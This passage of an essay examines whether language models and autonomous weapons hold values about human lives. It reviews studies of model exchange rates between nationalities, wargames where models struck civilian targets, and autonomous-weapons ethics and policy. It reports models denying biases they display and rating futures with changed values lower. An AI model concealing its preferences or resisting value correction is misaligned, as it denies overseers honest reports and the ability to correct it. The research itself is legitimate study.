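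With this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It would give up about ten Christians for one atheist, and it rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They call such results "deeply ingrained biases", and add that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

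The rates are easy to misread because they can rise even when the model's preference for one Southlander over one Northlander stays the same. When both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their values of b. If a falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example and d stays at 2.3, the rate rises from 10 to 100 because the model's choices depend less on how many people it saves.

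A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from weak sensitivity to numbers. A model that barely distinguished between saving ten people and saving a thousand could have an enormous exchange rate even if it only slightly favoured one country. This insensitivity to numbers would be terrible in a system that helps plan attacks, but it isn't the same as placing a low value on American lives.

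The curve also gives each extra life less weight than the one before. When a is 1, the second life saved adds 0.69 to the utility, while the 101st adds about 0.01. By contrast, the weapon that loses one point per death loses as much for the 101st death as for the second.

### What if the model can decline to choose?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking of nationalities came from forcing the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they had GPT-4o compare every pair of the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis, in both orders and three times over. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the middle option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared.

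Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question. A chooser that is indifferent but has to pick needs some way to break the tie. The weapon in the valley broke a tie between two tanks by distance, and a language model might break one by some association with a country's name. The tie-breaker could be perfectly consistent and produce a neat ranking without reflecting any view about whose life is worth more.

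A tie-breaker can't explain a preference for saving one person over ten, though. Someone who values all lives equally has no reason to choose between one American and one Japanese person, but has a good reason to save ten Americans over one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country and did not calculate exchange rates between lives, so their experiment casts more doubt on the ranking of nationalities than on the claim that GPT-4o would give up ten lives for one.

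Developers train models to be even-handed, so the neutral answers may also be a formula the model learned for sensitive questions. A manager can sincerely say in a survey that she has no preference between men and women and still hire men whenever two candidates are close. With people, we usually trust the hiring record more than the survey. GPT-4o's neutral answers and the answers that show a preference both come from training, and neither kind is obviously the real one.

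The format closer to how people will use the model matters more in practice. For example, an officer who asks for a ranked list of 200 targets gives the model no way to answer "No preference".

### Order, wording and time to think

Even frontier models sometimes chose by letter when they had no clear favourite. In these cases GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. If a model answers "A" in all 20 attempts, each outcome is chosen ten times, because each was option A half the time. They found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better.

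The better fit shows that averaging is sensible, but not that the model is indifferent when it picks by letter. If the model had a habit of picking the first letter whatever the options, averaging would remove that habit and improve the fit just as well.

Mazeika and colleagues also made superficial changes to the questions, such as translating them into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues found much less stability in opinion surveys. They gave five models the same questions but reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

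These results may be compatible, because the broad ranking could be stable while finer comparisons between groups of people shift with the wording. A correlation over a varied list of outcomes can stay high even if Japan and Italy swap places, since both still rank far above the kayak.

A seemingly small change can also alter what the question means. The original prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model might treat them as two pieces of news. News that ten people survived a serious illness may be unsurprising from a rich country, but more surprising, and arguably better, from a country with few hospitals. A model could prefer the second piece of news without valuing those patients more. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem among their limitations, since each model can assume its own starting point.

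When a critic informally reran the test with the options worded as clearer alternatives, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. One of the paper's authors has said that the exchange rates come much closer to one when models reason before they answer. So the most extreme rates seem to come from models that have to answer in one letter without reasoning, and presumably no one should want a machine to decide whom to save that way.

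### Do the choices predict anything else?

If a model really prefers one outcome, we might expect it to show that preference without being asked. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence of consistency, although the models were still only answering questions about what they would choose.

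*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a more demanding test. It first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. The consistency is therefore not limited to GPT-4o, though developers have since released stronger models than these seven.

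Next, they told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. In one version the outcome was near the top of that model's ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. A panel of language models then compared the two pieces of writing without being told which version each came from.

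Over 8,400 comparisons, the models' writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since their writing won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard. They also reacted to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their writing won only 40.5% of the time against writing with no sponsor.

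A model may reliably choose to save people from a particular country, yet write no better when its essay would save them. Zhou and Ackerman infer that coherent choices are not evidence of an incentive that affects other behaviour. This is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-5.4 mini secretly works for the nationality it favours.

However, the experiment does not prove that the model has no preference, because it tests only whether a preference affects effort. A surgeon may hope more strongly that one patient survives than another and still operate equally well on both. A preference about lives could instead affect choices, such as which patient gets the last bed.

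Other results suggest that some preferences affect such decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose actions with uncertain outcomes. From these choices, researchers inferred trade-offs such as how much worse a false alarm was than a missed case. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. A similar trade-off determines a firing threshold, so an army that wanted to know how a model would weigh wrongful attacks against missed tanks should observe its choices instead of asking it.

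Coherence also seems to depend on the subject. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports that coherent preferences were rare in trade-offs designed for AI systems. Some models changed their choices only beyond a certain threshold, and some made no trade-off at all. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the estimates were $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should be willing to pay $10 to swap the $20 item for the $30 one. The models' answers departed from this pattern too much for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully. These judgements are about somebody else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict the findings about the models' own. But they show that a model can rank things sensibly and still be unreliable about how much better one thing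 is than another, which an exchange rate between lives depends on.

### Choosing simulated targets

None of these experiments involves an attack. Earlier wargames with language models mostly tested whether the models would escalate a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that kind of simulation to study which targets the models chose to strike.

Drinkall ran 90 multi-turn crisis simulations set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 playing countries. The models chose from a catalogue of actions, some of which hit civilian or dual-use objects. Drinkall measured tolerance of civilian harm using a simulated casualty value based on figures in US military doctrine.

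All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Llama's average casualty value was 28.4 and Gemini's was 17.6. Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The gap between Llama and Gemini is fairly good evidence of different thin preferences, since both played the same kind of crisis. The rise over time is harder to interpret. The models may have become more tolerant of civilian deaths, or the later stages of the crisis may have given them more reason to attack targets near civilians. The trade-off implied by a casualty limit similarly changes with the available targets. Language models also learn from war stories, which tend to get worse before they end, so a model could choose a bloodier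 strike on the tenth day because it is continuing that pattern.

Many of these choices also concern the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians, not proportionality. They may reflect indifference to civilians or the model's failure to apply the legal category.

Drinkall tested the ordinary public versions of three models, and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave or to compare the models with an objectively correct answer. All three models are also old now. Vals AI ran a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a simulation of the Minab strike, but how often the model selected the school doesn't by itself show whether it recognised a school and attacked it anyway or mistook the building for part of the naval base. Only an attack on a school it had recognised would tell us anything about how it weighs children's lives.

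Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. In this simulation, an army that replaced Gemini with Llama would have carried out more civilian strikes even if nobody had changed a casualty limit. People would still choose the model, but they might do so by comparing speed and cost.

### Is a trained value just a price that nobody typed?

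Developers can change a value that a model learned in training, much as they can change a programmed one, without having to argue for the change. Mazeika and colleagues did this with a small version of Llama 3.1. They used another language model to simulate panels of American citizens, recorded how the panels voted on pairs of outcomes, and trained Llama to match the votes. On questions it had not seen in training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The same procedure would presumably have taught the model bigoted preferences if the simulated citizens had held them.

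Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed. They say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes, though it might look like attachment to their values. Even if models are attached to their values, that isn't a sign that the values are moral, since fanatics are attached to theirs too.

Where the value came from can't settle the question for language models, just as it couldn't for soldiers. The more important difference between the weapon and a language model is what else each contains. The weapon that subtracts points for a death contains nothing that could conflict with that penalty. A language model that picks one Japanese person over ten Americans can also write a good essay on why nationality shouldn't affect the worth of a life. Its choices can therefore contradict its stated principles,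 as the officer's casualty limit contradicted her belief in fairness until she noticed the conflict and changed the limit.

To test whether a model does something similar, researchers could measure its exchange rates, give it a sound argument for treating nationalities equally, and measure the rates again in unrelated tasks. They would also need to try an equally fluent bad argument, for example that people in poor countries matter less because they earn less. If both arguments moved the rates by the same amount, the model would be suggestible. If only the sound argument moved them, and the change lasted, a functionalist would have some reason to call the new preference moral. Philosophers who think moral judgement requires feeling would still disagree.

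None of the experiments described here does this. The closest is the report that exchange rates approach one when models reason before choosing. The models may be correcting a bias in light of a principle they accept, but they may just as easily be writing out the approved sentence about human equality and then choosing whatever fits it.

The evidence best supports the view that language models have preferences about lives in the thin sense, at least when the question is asked in the same way. Several models choose consistently, and different models behave differently in the same simulated war. The dramatic exchange rates are much less certain, and much of their size is probably an artefact of one-letter answers, ambiguous wording and the fitted curve. There is no good evidence yet that these models hold any preference because of what lives are worth.

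### Why this doesn't apply to the weapon in the valley

Results on chat models do not apply to a system that recognises targets. The software in the valley learned only from labelled images. It has never processed text about Japan or a hospital, and it has no way to represent a choice between ten lives and one. Evidence that GPT-4o has a bias between nationalities is no reason to think that a tank detector has one. A detector can still be less accurate in some countries than in others, but that would be an error in recognising what is in the picture.

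The experiments bear more directly on software that helps people plan attacks, such as Maven with Claude. Drinkall lists several other American projects, including Thunderforge, which uses language models to draft operations plans and simulate possible courses of action. Another is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning. A language model in such a system could influence which targets reach a commander, and so which civilians are at risk, before any weapon is launched. But further training can change a model's choices as much as it changed Llama's, so results from the public chatbot are only a reason to test the adapted system.

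If engineers put a language model inside the weapon, for example to describe what the camera sees and decide whether to attack, they would have to test the whole weapon for preferences about the people in the house, as well as for its ability to recognise the tank.

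## Does it matter morally if a weapon has no values of its own?

If the modest conclusion is right, the weapon in the valley has no moral preferences. Some critics think armies shouldn't use it for that reason, because something that can't grasp the worth of a life shouldn't take one. Some defenders see the lack of preferences as harmless or even useful, because a weapon that has no desires won't shoot out of hatred or fear.

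### Can a weapon respect the people it kills?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have power over human life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks the public expects meaningful human control of weapons and that the law should require it. He also suspects that human dignity requires a person, not a robot, to bring about any death in war. MacIntosh (2021) disputes Asaro's view in *Fire and Forget*.

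Leveringhaus points out that the dignity argument depends on what makes killing in war permissible. In one tradition, permissibility depends partly on the killer's state of mind, so a killer who doesn't appreciate the value of life may be doing wrong. In another, it depends on the target. If a tank crew have made themselves liable to attack by posing an unjust threat, it doesn't matter what the attacker thinks or whether it can think.

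That reply works much better for the tank's crew than for the family in the house, who threaten nobody. Leveringhaus sets out Walzer's conditions for killing civilians as a side effect. The attacker must foresee the deaths without intending them, must not use them as a means, must keep them proportionate, and must take due care. A strike by the weapon in the valley could meet the first two conditions, since it would destroy the tank just as well if the house were empty. The strike might also be proportionate by luck, but due care has to be deliberate. The weapon can carry out a precaution, such as waiting for the tank to move, but a person has to decide how much delay or danger to accept for the family's sake.

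Leveringhaus also replies to the dignity argument with his example of high-altitude NATO pilots, who probably gave little thought to the value of life. He argues that if their raids didn't violate anyone's dignity, a machine's inability to appreciate life doesn't pose a distinctive threat to dignity either. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would help the case for pacifism, or none do.

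The comparison gives us a reason to treat the bombing and the weapon alike, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable. A critic could condemn both without becoming a pacifist, because she could still accept a soldier shooting an attacker whom he can see and whose death he takes seriously.

Staff officers also took part in the raids. They chose the coordinates and, if they did their job properly, thought about who lived nearby. If that is enough to respect the people on the ground, the appreciation of life doesn't have to come from the pilot or the weapon. A commander who sets a limit of two deaths after thinking hard about the villagers could supply it. If she copies the number from last week's order without thinking, nobody supplies it, and the critics are right about that strike, just as they would be about a bombing raid that staff officers planned with as little thought.

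MacIntosh also imagines a person who is about to be captured by jihadists and can choose between a quick death by machine and a slow beheading. He thinks anyone would choose the machine, but that shows only that people prefer a quick death to a slow one. His better point is that a human killer might add to the victim's anguish, because the killer could show mercy and chooses not to, whereas a death by machine is more like a death in a natural disaster.

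He also asks why we should object to machines harming us when we accept their help. Someone dying of thirst would drink water dropped by a supply drone without worrying about the indignity. But we ask people to justify killing us, which we don't normally do when they give us water. The family would complain that nobody had considered whether destroying the tank was worth their lives, and nobody needs to make a judgment like that before dropping a bottle of water.

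MacIntosh adds that even if death by machine is bad in itself, it may be the lesser evil, just as it makes sense to grab a hot doorknob to escape a burning building. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the dignity argument rules out autonomous weapons whatever the consequences.

### What is lost if a weapon can't refuse?

Leveringhaus thinks people are still right to sense that something is missing when a weapon kills without supervision. His explanation, the Argument from Human Agency, is that a soldier can decline to carry out a killing that the rules permit, but a weapon that has selected its target can't.

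On the usual view of war, an enemy soldier washing his shirt in a stream is a legitimate target, so shooting him would not violate his rights. A soldier might still spare him out of pity. Leveringhaus values this because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, so rights "do not always tell the whole moral story".

The argument can't support an absolute ban, because nobody is obliged to spare the man at the stream. If killing him by machine violated his dignity, many moral theories would forbid it however many lives the machine saved elsewhere. But large enough benefits can outweigh the loss of human agency. Leveringhaus therefore says that the humanitarian gains must be high and that defenders of the weapons must prove them.

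Suppose that human crews would kill 40 enemy soldiers and six civilians in a campaign, and would let five other soldiers go. The weapon would kill all 45 soldiers but only three civilians. It is better by three lives if we count only civilians, but it kills more people in total, 48 instead of 46. Leveringhaus gives us a reason to count the five soldiers, but doesn't say how to weigh their lives against those of the three civilians.

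He also doubts that the gains exist yet. Autonomous weapons can't reliably tell combatants from civilians, so people would still do the fighting that requires telling them apart, and would still make mistakes and commit crimes. He thinks that, with current technology, the weapons are unlikely to perform better than people anyway.

A person who can decline a permitted killing can also commit a forbidden one. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering 17 civilians. Removing people from the point of attack would prevent some such killings, but also some acts of mercy. How much it matters that a weapon can't refuse therefore depends partly on how often soldiers spare people and how often they go beyond their orders.

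The argument seems stronger for the family beside the tank than for the soldier at the stream. A pilot who spares the soldier is being generous, but a pilot who turns back because she thinks three civilian deaths are too many, even though her orders allow three, may be correcting a commander's mistake. Without her, nobody checks the commander's judgement at the last moment. A human override would help only if the operator had a real chance to use it. Leveringhaus acknowledges that this chance might be vanishingly small, in which case a supervised weapon would differ less from an autonomous one.

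### Moral control or human control?

MacIntosh rejects the demand for human control. He argues that if we had to choose between a wicked person who would kill someone who didn't deserve it and a good robot that would kill only people who did, we would choose the robot. So he thinks what matters is "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

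He also argues that a last-minute human decision can make things worse. A commander may think more clearly before launch than in the confusion of battle. If she knew from the start that compassion would tempt her to call off a justified attack, feeling that compassion later doesn't give her a new reason to do so. She would have a new reason if she learned that many more people would die than she had expected. A weapon with a casualty limit could respond to that information, because its estimate would rise above the limit.

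MacIntosh considers an objection drawn from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Somebody about to kill may realise that any death is more horrible than she had thought, even if the expected number of deaths hasn't changed, but the weapon can't realise this. MacIntosh replies that where people expect to learn something like this, they should keep the weapon recallable or build one that can learn it too. Otherwise they can learn afterwards by visiting the site, talking to witnesses and relatives, and studying film of the attack. This is a serious answer for an army that attacks hundreds of tanks under the same limit, because what people learn from the first strikes could lower the limit for the rest. But it depends on somebody actually talking to the relatives, and any change comes too late for the families of people killed in the first strikes.

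The example of the good robot also avoids the hardest part of proportionality. The robot kills only people who deserve to die, but nobody in the house does, and the question is whether destroying the tank is important enough to justify killing them. Somebody has to decide that, and MacIntosh assumes that the person launching the weapon has morally approvable goals and bears the laws of war in mind. But the weapon in the valley would apply a callous commander's limit on civilian deaths in the same way.

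For this weapon, moral control has to come from people who use good judgment before launch. MacIntosh is right that human control isn't enough by itself. The Israeli officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike had human control, but it is doubtful that they had much moral control.

MacIntosh hopes machines could also spare people's consciences. Commanders already delegate decisions about whom to kill to subordinates, partly because nobody could bear to make them all. He suggests delegating some to a "morally discerning but morally conscienceless machine", which wouldn't suffer from making them. The weapon in the valley isn't morally discerning, so a commander can't pass the judgement on to it, and nobody has made that judgement unless she did when she set the limit.

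### Does a weapon without desires keep to the rules better?

The other claimed advantage is that a system without desires has no motive to get around a limit on civilian deaths. Zając suggested that a pilot who wants a strike to succeed may lower his estimate of the deaths until the strike falls within the limit.

A system can be biased without wanting anything. Suppose a weapon may attack a house only if the strike would kill no more than four people. A strike would kill everyone inside, and the software estimates how many people that is by counting active phones and assuming two people per phone. In a town, a family of eight has four phones, so the software counts eight people and the weapon doesn't attack. In a poor village, another family of eight shares two phones, so the software counts four people and the weapon attacks, killing all eight.

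The software's error puts poor villagers in as much danger as malice would, even though the software has none. Engineers may find this kind of error more easily than a pilot's wishful thinking, because they can run the software on thousands of houses and compare its estimates with a census. Until they find it, every weapon running the software will make the same mistake.

The people around the weapon still have motives. A commander who wants a strike to go ahead can raise the limit, drop it (as the Israeli army did with its daily cap), or choose the estimation method that gives the lowest figure.

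### Who answers for the numbers?

If a weapon supplies no values of its own, the people who choose its settings have to answer for the values those settings express.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | Commanders, within their rules of engagement | Why the weapon may attack this class of thing |
| Cost of a wrongful attack compared with a missed target | Designers and the officials who approve the weapon | Why the ratio is nine and not 99 |
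| Casualty limit | Commanders and their superiors | Why two deaths are acceptable for this kind of target |
| Ranking of targets within the category | Engineers, sometimes by default | Why a nearer tank comes before one with nobody beside it |

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, because nobody can foresee everything such a weapon will do and it seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't foresee. Leveringhaus replies that those who launch the weapon know it may behave in unforeseen ways and choose to impose that risk on everyone nearby, so they can be held accountable for whether taking the risk was reasonable. MacIntosh also accepts that commanders may be to blame if they delegate to a highly unpredictable machine, though he thinks a small risk of disaster can be worth taking for a large enough moral gain.

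Suppose the limit is three civilian deaths and a strike kills nine civilians. If the staff carefully forecast three deaths but relatives arrived unexpectedly a minute before impact, perhaps nobody is to blame. If the staff relied on population figures they knew were out of date, the staff are to blame. If the weapon could have selected an equally good target beside an empty barn, whoever wrote or approved the ranking rule should have to explain why it didn't.

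Suppose the strike kills exactly three civilians, as forecast, and destroys a truck of little military value. Investigators who look only for malfunctions will find nothing wrong, because the weapon and the forecast both worked. The mistake was allowing three deaths for a truck, and they will find it only if they ask the commander to justify that number.

Spreading these choices among many people makes it harder to get an explanation for them. MacIntosh sees a benefit in some uncertainty about who is responsible. He imagines several operators who, like a firing squad, each launch a drone at the same target and never learn whose was fatal, so that none of them carries the guilt alone. That may be kind to the operators, but the same uncertainty about who set a casualty limit would be disastrous, because a relative who asked why the limit was three might find that each official thought another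 had chosen it.

States can at least pay compensation. Leveringhaus notes that the United States paid people affected by Bales's attack, although Bales had acted alone and outside the chain of command. If a state can answer for a soldier who disobeyed, it can answer for a weapon that did what it was programmed to do. But paying compensation doesn't establish who should have set the limit on civilian deaths lower, or ensure that anyone lowers it.

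### What US policy requires

US policy requires human judgement but doesn't specify when people must exercise it. The Pentagon says the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgement fits every case. Since the Directive covers weapons that attack without further human intervention, a commander who sets a casualty limit before launch could presumably satisfy it.

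The Directive also covers civilian harm, and the 2023 version kept the 2012 version's terms on this. When the first version came out, the Federation of American Scientists reported that it was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. So the law and commanders set the limit on civilian deaths, and designers have to make it unlikely that a weapon will exceed it.

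The June 2026 order to update the Directive adds little on this point, and no updated text seems to be public yet. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't discuss who must weigh the deaths of foreign civilians. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over force.

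A revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any, though it adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

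Congress may make the requirements for autonomous weapons more precise. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records would help investigators discover, for example, that a weapon ranked tanks by distance. But investigators wouldn't learn why a commander allowed three civilian deaths unless she also had to record her reasons.

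### The Red Cross, the UN talks and Britain

The ICRC wants people to make these decisions. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told Al Jazeera that she objected to having life-and-death decisions "determined by programming, determined by an algorithm", a remark repeated in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for restrictions on the rest. A ban on targeting people wouldn't directly help the family in the valley, because the weapon is aiming at the tank. A restriction the ICRC proposed in 2021 would help them more, because it would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. That would largely remove the need to decide in advance how many civilian deaths to accept.

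The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not settled who must weigh civilian harm. Before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument.

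*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. Existing law still applies, so an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful whether or not a person approves the individual strike.

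Britain's stated policy since 2022 has been that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording is about as flexible as the American one and leaves unclear whether a casualty limit set before launch would be enough. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, lists the American and British formulas among three that Australia's military partners base on the same law. According to the Guardian's account in Banner and Backbone, Britain was among the countries at the Geneva talks that preferred a non-binding agreement.

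### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies a language model can also try to limit what armies use it for. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, published in June 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, which would attack without human approval. The refusal did not set an acceptable number of civilian deaths, and it doesn't seem to have ruled out software that suggests targets to people, since the US military reportedly used Claude for that in the war against Iran.

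The June memorandum is meant to take this kind of control away from suppliers. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a reasonable case for requiring approval of changes, because Drinkall's simulations suggest that different models tolerate different amounts of civilian harm, so an unannounced update could change which targets a model recommends.

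But the rule also applies to improvements. If a supplier found that its model tended to rank targets beside crowded houses too highly, it could not correct the model without the government's approval. Officials who knew about the problem and withheld approval would share responsibility for the strikes that followed.
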